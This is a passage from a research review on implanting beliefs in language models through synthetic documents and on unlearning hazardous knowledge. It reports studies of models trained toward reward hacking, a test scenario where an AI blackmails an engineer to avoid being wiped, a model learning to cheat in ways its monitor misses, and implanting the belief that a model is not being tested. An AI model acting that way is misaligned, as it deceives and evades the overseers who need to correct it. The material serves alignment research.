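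### A described world in place of a triple

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Their procedure, which they adapted from earlier work at Anthropic, has four steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
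2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for documents of each type.
3. Have it write the documents, criticize them and revise them.
4. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the target model to predict the next token.

Each synthetic document begins with a short tag, which the training loss excludes. Without the tag and the web pages, the model mentioned the implanted fact too often in answers about other topics.

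A few facts can produce many documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact, 40 ideas for each type, and one to ten documents for each idea. That makes 33,000 ideas, and about 180,000 documents if every number from one to ten is equally likely.

The researchers decide what the documents contain, and training determines which weights change, without anyone choosing a layer, token or neuron.

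A long description can also settle questions that a triple leaves open, such as how the Eiffel Tower came to be in Rome. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, so it weakens faster with distance than real gravity does. Whoever writes the description has to decide whether this changes the length of a year on Earth or whether something keeps it the same.

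Slocum and colleagues still call their method knowledge editing and cite the papers on ROME and RippleEdits. They also aim to change a chosen fact, but their method doesn't require that fact to be stored in a particular place.

### Belief depth

They wanted to know whether a model believes an implanted fact or only repeats it. They define belief depth as how much the fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training, and they measure it in three ways.

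- **Generality:** does the model use the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it? For the cake claim, they had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- **Robustness:** does the fact survive a challenge? They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns.
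- **Internal representation:** do linear probes classify the implanted claim as true?

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B and compared their method with two others. The first was a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message), for which they used the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME and MEMIT. Because AlphaEdit takes single facts, they split each universe context into one-sentence edits.

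AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompting and synthetic documents both led Llama to use most of the false facts in tasks and estimates, but the prompted model often abandoned them when challenged. The model trained on documents mostly maintained them, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent by citing details from the universe context. Longer reasoning also did little to make models reject the false facts. In one answer, Qwen3-32B noted that 350 °F was common advice but still chose the implanted 450 °F.

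The comparison with AlphaEdit is somewhat uneven, since synthetic document training had 40,000 documents and AlphaEdit had a list of sentences. Model editors also tend to do worse as edits accumulate. But when Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of the universe context instead, they found that the variety of the documents, not just the amount of text, was a key reason the implanted facts generalized so well.

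The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up under challenge; the strictest probes detected none |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held up; the strictest probes missed three of five |
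| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but the strictest probes detected it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge, and the strictest probes detected it |

The ordinary probes learned to separate true from false answers to 200 general knowledge questions. They usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except with the most egregious claims. But they did the same for prompted models, which dropped the claims when someone argued with them. Passing an ordinary truth probe is therefore weak evidence of a deep belief.

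For the strictest probes, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these topics to tell true from false and tested it on the remaining one. If such a probe detects a false claim, that doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

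The method therefore worked best where the model had least to unlearn. The model's original training data could not contradict claims about events that happened after it was collected. Llama even favoured many of these false claims over the true versions before it was trained on the synthetic documents, because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising.

### Test models with known beliefs

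Alignment researchers want to implant beliefs partly to build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw or belief. Researchers can use them to test methods for finding hidden problems, which is hard to do on an ordinary model because nobody knows what there is to find. Implanted beliefs could also help with evaluations. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, so researchers might try to make it believe that it's in real use or that it could misbehave unnoticed.

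Each new set of beliefs normally requires another round of training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever appears in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing the fact that the document assumed. They then put facts that were not in the training data in the tag, and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3-8B to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

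This resembles Levesque's TELL operation more than any edit to the weights does, though probably by accident. A user adds a statement, the model works out some of its consequences, and the user can retract the statement by deleting it. The model abandoned these beliefs under challenge more often than beliefs implanted one at a time. In early trials on alignment scenarios, the tag did not work clearly better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

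### Documents about the model itself

The same technique can change what a model believes about itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in its training tasks but contained no examples of it doing so. The models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on which documents they were trained on.

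In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to improve a model's behaviour. They generated documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In a test scenario where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being wiped, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses.

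They also converted the documents into conversations with the same content, and found that the documents taught the facts better. They suggest that models get most of their information from documents, and mainly learn how to use it from conversations. A model trained on conversations full of unfamiliar claims might learn that the assistant makes things up. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report a similar advantage for documents in a study of reasoning about animal welfare. A model trained on documents scored 77%, and one trained on instructions and responses scored 40%.

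Kutasov and colleagues argue that the models mostly learned to act on their constitution, not just recite it, because models that recalled it better also blackmailed less. That correlation is only moderately reassuring, since the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behavior separately. The beliefs a model attributed to Claude also differed from those it gave as its own when asked "what do you think".

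Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* suggests that recitation is a real risk. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about traits they wanted it to have. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Adding example conversations worked better, and training on documents often improved the results further.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why the two kinds of training might complement each other. They trained two models on different documents, then on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. The first model went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American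 political positions. The documents seem to have supplied a reason for the preferences, and the conversations led each model to act on that reason.

The combination also worked in a more serious test, where an AI agent could do harm to avoid being replaced. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time before the training and 5% afterwards, and neither part of the training alone reduced the rate nearly as much. In one of the two models tested, though, training only on example conversations worked about as well when there were enough of them and they included written reasoning.

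OpenAI had less success with documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had reported that training on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs shifts a model's behaviour in the same direction. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one version of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of that project's documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, then trained both to reason. The two versions differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations, where both versions behaved somewhat better than a model trained on no such documents. In agent tasks, neither kind of document made a significant difference overall.

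If documents about bad AIs help as much as documents about good ones, the model probably isn't adopting the behaviour they describe. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may make the subject of alignment more prominent. But its experiment deliberately left out safety training, so the model never practised the good behaviour in conversation. That practice was one of the two things that produced the effect Li and colleagues found. OpenAI's documents were also mostly fictional scenarios about AIs in general, whereas Kutasov and colleagues included many documents about Claude.

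Anthropic has since become more cautious about how broadly alignment training works. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Is it belief?

Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. Newell would have accepted this if the behaviour was consistent enough to predict, but it often isn't. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. This fits the finding that a model can have a fact in one format and lack it in another. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that the measures of belief are the main problem with this research, because language models have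 "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" and no crisp beliefs to check.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) devised a test that doesn't require asking the model anything. It concerns reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored to get credit for it, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. A known remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit them, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour.

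If documents can implant a real belief that reward hacking is acceptable, they should also reduce the misalignment that follows when a model learns to reward hack. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 such documents. It then expressed the belief far more often, including in debates and when judging its own reward hacking. But after it learned to reward hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its scores on their combined measure of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

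Other documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect. The original model didn't make this connection, but a model trained on the documents gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to reward hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but may not override an existing one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour in general. They suggest that the amount of text may be the reason, since their 200 million tokens are few compared with the hundreds of billions or more in a model's original training.

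This is good evidence that the usual tests can overestimate the strength of an implanted belief, although it comes from one model and one set of coding tasks. It may be weaker evidence about factual claims such as cake temperatures, the only kind Slocum and colleagues tested, because "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement. The successful remedy may also have worked better because it put the reassurance in every training prompt, whereas the model had to recall the implanted belief without a reminder. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the reassuring prompts worked unreliably on the model that had also been trained on the documents.

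Some of the internal evidence gives more support to calling an implanted fact a "belief". Sutradhar and Roger translated activations in the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false claim, but much rarer after a model had been trained on documents about that claim. They still appeared when the trained model processed other false claims.

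### Side effects and honesty

Training a model on documents about invented things can make it worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger gave models prompts of the form "Is the Ondari River real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability of "real" as the next word for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones. Models with facts implanted one at a time lost much of the original model's ability to tell the two apart. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a standard test of capabilities would have missed the damage.

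Google DeepMind's researchers saw severe losses of capability from training on documents, and spent weeks getting the method to work. They had fewer problems when they started from a model that hadn't yet learned to hold conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that many published test models follow instructions less well than the models they were made from. A method that finds the hidden belief in such a model may do worse on an ordinary one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject also makes that subject easy to detect by comparing the model's activations before and after training. Steps that reduced these traces also affected how well training implanted the false facts.

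It may also be dishonest to implant falsehoods at all, because a model that believes a false claim will pass it on to users, often with invented support. One of Sutradhar and Roger's models made up authorities for a false fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger regard their method as a research tool, not one for models in public use, which answers most of this objection as long as the test models stay in the laboratory.

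It is less clear whether training on documents about a model's character implants false facts. Kutasov and colleagues tried some documents that described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and these are true however Claude behaves. Others described how Claude tends to behave. Those descriptions may be false when written and become true through the training, whereas training can't make the false claim about the cake true.

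The harder case is implanting a false belief about the model's own situation, such as that nobody is testing it. Papers describing this practice are public, and later models will probably train on them. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs persisted even in models that knew about the technique, so it may keep working for a while. But a model that knows its developers implant false beliefs has some reason to doubt them when they tell it the truth.

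## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

AI developers would prefer that their models lacked some knowledge altogether, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, though, and users can still extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal training. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

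The surest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to leave the dangerous text out of its training data. But developers often identify that text only after training, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of repeating a large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlearning is meant to produce the same result by changing the trained model.

### WMDP and RMU

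*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for this kind of unlearning. The first version of WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the test asked about closely related knowledge instead. They also held back 122 sensitive biology questions. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy.

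Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, which they first called CUT and which later papers call RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU doesn't search for the place where a model keeps a fact. It trains the model to minimize

L = ‖h(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here h is the model's vector at one chosen layer, and h₀ is the vector the original model had there. The direction u is random, and the researcher sets the numbers c and α. The first term pushes the vectors for dangerous text towards a meaningless one, and the second keeps the vectors for ordinary text as they were. Only the chosen layer and the two below it change. (CUT used a direction that pointed from "You are an expert" prompts to "You are a novice" prompts.)

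The method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* argues that WMDP can hide such damage, because few MMLU questions cover subjects close to the knowledge the method removes.

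Li and colleagues thought the knowledge was gone. Linear probes on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than guessing, and an automated jailbreak search that quickly worked on the original model got gibberish from the unlearned one. But the probe result is weak evidence, because RMU scrambles activations, and a probe that reads them would find little even if the weights still held the knowledge.

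### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without referring to any location. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If an unlearning method has removed this fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from chance variation, from those of a model that had learned 1949. Write Y for the right answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method. Then the requirement is

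I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it indirectly. They trained unlearned models further on some of the supposedly removed facts and then tested them on the others. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. For all three methods they tested, including RMU, accuracy on the other facts returned to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same training. The extra training probably didn't supply the answers, because when they tried it with invented birthdays that a model had never seen, its accuracy on the remaining birthdays reached only 31.2%.

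Restoring fifty of a hundred deleted triples in a knowledge base doesn't bring back the other fifty, but retraining a network on some of the facts it has unlearned can bring back others. The small matrix memory that held the capitals of France and Chile shows how. Suppose a later step multiplies the memory's output by a number g, and unlearning lowers g from 1 to 0 but leaves the matrix unchanged. Neither capital comes out any more. If someone retrains the network on France alone, the easiest correction is to raise g back to 1, and Chile's key then returns Santiago again.

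If a method hid every fact by a separate change, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. They also found that two of the three methods did much better on facts the model had learned in a short extra round of training, with under 35% recoverable. Experiments that first teach a model invented facts can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

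Deeb and Roger grant that safety doesn't require removing the knowledge, as long as it is hard enough to reach. However, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports an earlier finding that unlearned models resist attack about as well as models with ordinary safety training, the safeguard that unlearning was supposed to improve on.

Methods that adjust a finished model's existing weights did not do much better in 2026. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that on three of its four models, retraining restored the most knowledge after the unlearning methods that had looked best beforehand. In one case, though, retraining also raised the model's general accuracy from 26% to 55%. Unlearning had badly damaged that model overall, so some of the "recovered" knowledge was probably due to the repair of this general damage. Newer defences work better but are still incomplete.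 *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested models on biology questions where guessing would give a 75% error rate. Retraining lowered a standard unlearned model's error rate from 74% to 37%, while a protected model's was still 64% after retraining.

### Aiming at the layers that look facts up

RMU changes whichever layers the researcher picks. If a model looks up facts in particular layers, unlearning should presumably work better when applied to those layers. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that it does.

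Guo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which parts to train. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, ranks parts by their effect on the final answer. They suspected that it favours late parts that only turn a fact into a word, so the fact itself would survive training and could be retrieved another way. The second method looks for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the subject's vector. For a set of 1,567 athletes who play one of three sports, they trained probes to predict the sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so for that dataset they first identified the parts that write the answer directly, then the MLP layers that act through those parts.

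They reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each case they trained only the lookup layers, the parts chosen by causal tracing, or a random selection, all with the same number of parameters. The training used sentence completions, and only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the lost information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Using probes, they could also read the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited by tracing, so those edits had left the original fact in place and changed how the model processed it later.

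This is better evidence than a successful edit alone, which might have worked almost anywhere in the model. It also fits poorly with the idea that a model encodes each fact entirely separately for each format. In response to Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues argue that localization can help with editing, depending on the localization method. That seems right, since Hase and colleagues mainly tested causal tracing, and Guo and colleagues also got poor results with it.

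Still, the retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks. On CounterFact, retraining recovered nothing, whichever method they had used. When they edited the model to treat every player of one sport as a golfer, the methods did about equally well on most measures. The lookup layers were also the same for all the athletes. The result supports the claim that the model has a stage where it looks up facts of a certain kind, which is much weaker than the claim that it stores facts about each athlete in a separate place.

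### Choosing the place before training

All these methods try to deal with knowledge wherever it has ended up in a trained model. Developers can instead choose where the knowledge should go and train the model to store it there. Success would reveal little about where ordinary models store facts, since they aren't trained this way, but developers would know in advance what to delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. It improves on gradient routing, a technique from 2024. A gradient is the list of small changes to a model's parameters that would make it predict a given text better, and the method controls which of those changes take effect. To remove biology, the steps are:

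1. Reserve a few parameters in every layer. In the main experiment these belonged to 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer and one of the 32 attention heads.
2. Sort the training text into biology, text that is clearly about something else, and unlabelled text.
3. For text labelled as biology, run the whole model and compute the gradient as usual, but change only the reserved parameters.
4. For text labelled as something else, set the reserved parameters to zero while the model reads it, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
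5. For unlabelled text, train the whole model normally.
6. When training is over, set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

Unlabelled text will include some biology that the sorting missed. Once the reserved parameters have started to handle biology, this text should mostly change them too, even though nothing forces it to. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. One model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved parameters were deleted, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. The proportion that leaked into the rest of the model fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

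For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled articles by topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared masking with two kinds of data filtering. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they worked out how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each subject:

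| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It also made training on general knowledge slightly less efficient, whereas the filtered models were trained on other articles in the time saved. At any given level of general or neighbouring knowledge, the masked model had less biology knowledge than either filtered model.

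Even so, the weak filter looks rather good in this table, since it removed nearly as much biology with far less damage to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be practical in a setting like theirs. They favor masking because, they argue, large models learn so efficiently that even a few missed documents could matter, and catching nearly all of them means throwing away much else. They point out that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) caught 98% of hazardous documents, but most of what it flagged was harmless.

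Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give some reason to doubt the first part of that argument. They filtered out individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. In their largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000 in computation. (On the same scale, the 99% in the table is a factor of 100, though the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.)

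Masking held up well when Shilov and colleagues tried to teach the biology back. The masked and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model trained to unlearn biology with RMU needed 13 million. Some of the masked model's loss of biology knowledge seems to have been shallow, because it recovered faster at first than a weakly filtered model with the same general ability.

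These models are tiny by current standards and too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the evidence covers only how well they predict biology text, not what they could help someone do. None of these methods stops a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

Before the deletion, the masked model could in principle serve trusted users such as medical researchers. In the main experiment, it was bad at biology even before the deletion. A looser form of masking improved the model but made the removal somewhat less effective. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed this use further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They add a small module to each MLP layer for each category of sensitive knowledge and use the labels to decide which modules learn from which text. Developers can then switch each category on or off. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters,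 one such model approximated several models that were each trained with a different category filtered out of the data. AE Studio, the company where most of the team works, describes the research as preliminary.

### Moving knowledge in a trained model

Masking during the original training can't help with models that already exist. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move dangerous knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model used more for dangerous text than for general text. In further training, dangerous text could change only the new experts and general text only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to the rest as a clean-up.

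In a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, the biology score on WMDP fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. The more revealing figures come from another model, Intern-S2, because they show the effects of the deletion and the clean-up separately:

| | With the new experts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| After the clean-up | 61.9% | 29.6% |

Deleting the same number of old experts at random left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts did hold something specific. But deleting them lowered the score by only 15 points. The model could score above 60% with the old experts alone, or with the new experts after the old ones were cleaned. Jin and colleagues call their method relocation, but in this model it was closer to copying.

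The developers' main claim is that the removal lasts. After ordinary further training on text without life-science material, Qwen3.5's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a version unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the developers kept the new experts in place during the further training, where they could absorb relevant changes, and deleted them afterwards. Someone who downloaded the public model and trained it would not have those experts. Even with them in place, Intern-S2's score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

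Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the same idea to behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways, only one of which a monitor detected. When they penalized the detected cheating, the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, on about 26% of attempts. When they confined what the model learned from flagged attempts to a set of extra neurons, and deleted those neurons after training, every kind of cheating fell almost to zero. With this second method the monitor did not affect the rewards, so training did not reward the model for evading it.

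### Facts outside the main weights

The most direct way to make facts deletable is to store them in a database outside the model. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn to look up facts about people and things instead of memorizing them. A small annotator model, trained on examples from GPT-4o, extracts these facts from the training text and stores them as triples. The models learned to predict text more efficiently than standard ones and were more accurate about facts, with no loss in language understanding.

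Deleting a fact from such a database is as simple as deleting one from Wikidata, though the language model may also have learned the fact from text that the annotator missed. But the design covers only facts that fit in a triple. Much dangerous knowledge is about how to do something, and it's hard to see how a list of triples would contain it.

DeepSeek's Engram is a table inside the model, meant to save computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces it with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". An ordinary model takes several layers to work out whom this refers to, and at layer 3 its vector still seems to mean Wales, the country. Engram looks up the last few tokens directly, using several hash functions (fixed formulas that turn the tokens into row numbers) to select rows from large tables of trained vectors. A gate then compares the retrieved vector with the model's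 current one. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate lets little through when the two don't match, and tends to open for names and fixed phrases.

This is now done at large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters in two such modules, which look up runs of two, three and four tokens. Each length has eight hash functions, each with its own table of about 16 million rows.

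An engineer can calculate which rows of Engram's table a phrase will use before the model runs, which nobody can do for an ordinary MLP layer. But the rows are unlike database entries in other ways. "Princess Diana" and "Diana, Princess of Wales" lead to different rows, and unrelated phrases can share a row. The rows contain vectors learned in training, which people can't simply read. To make the model forget Diana, an engineer would have to find the rows for every phrase that names her, and the ordinary layers might still supply the facts.
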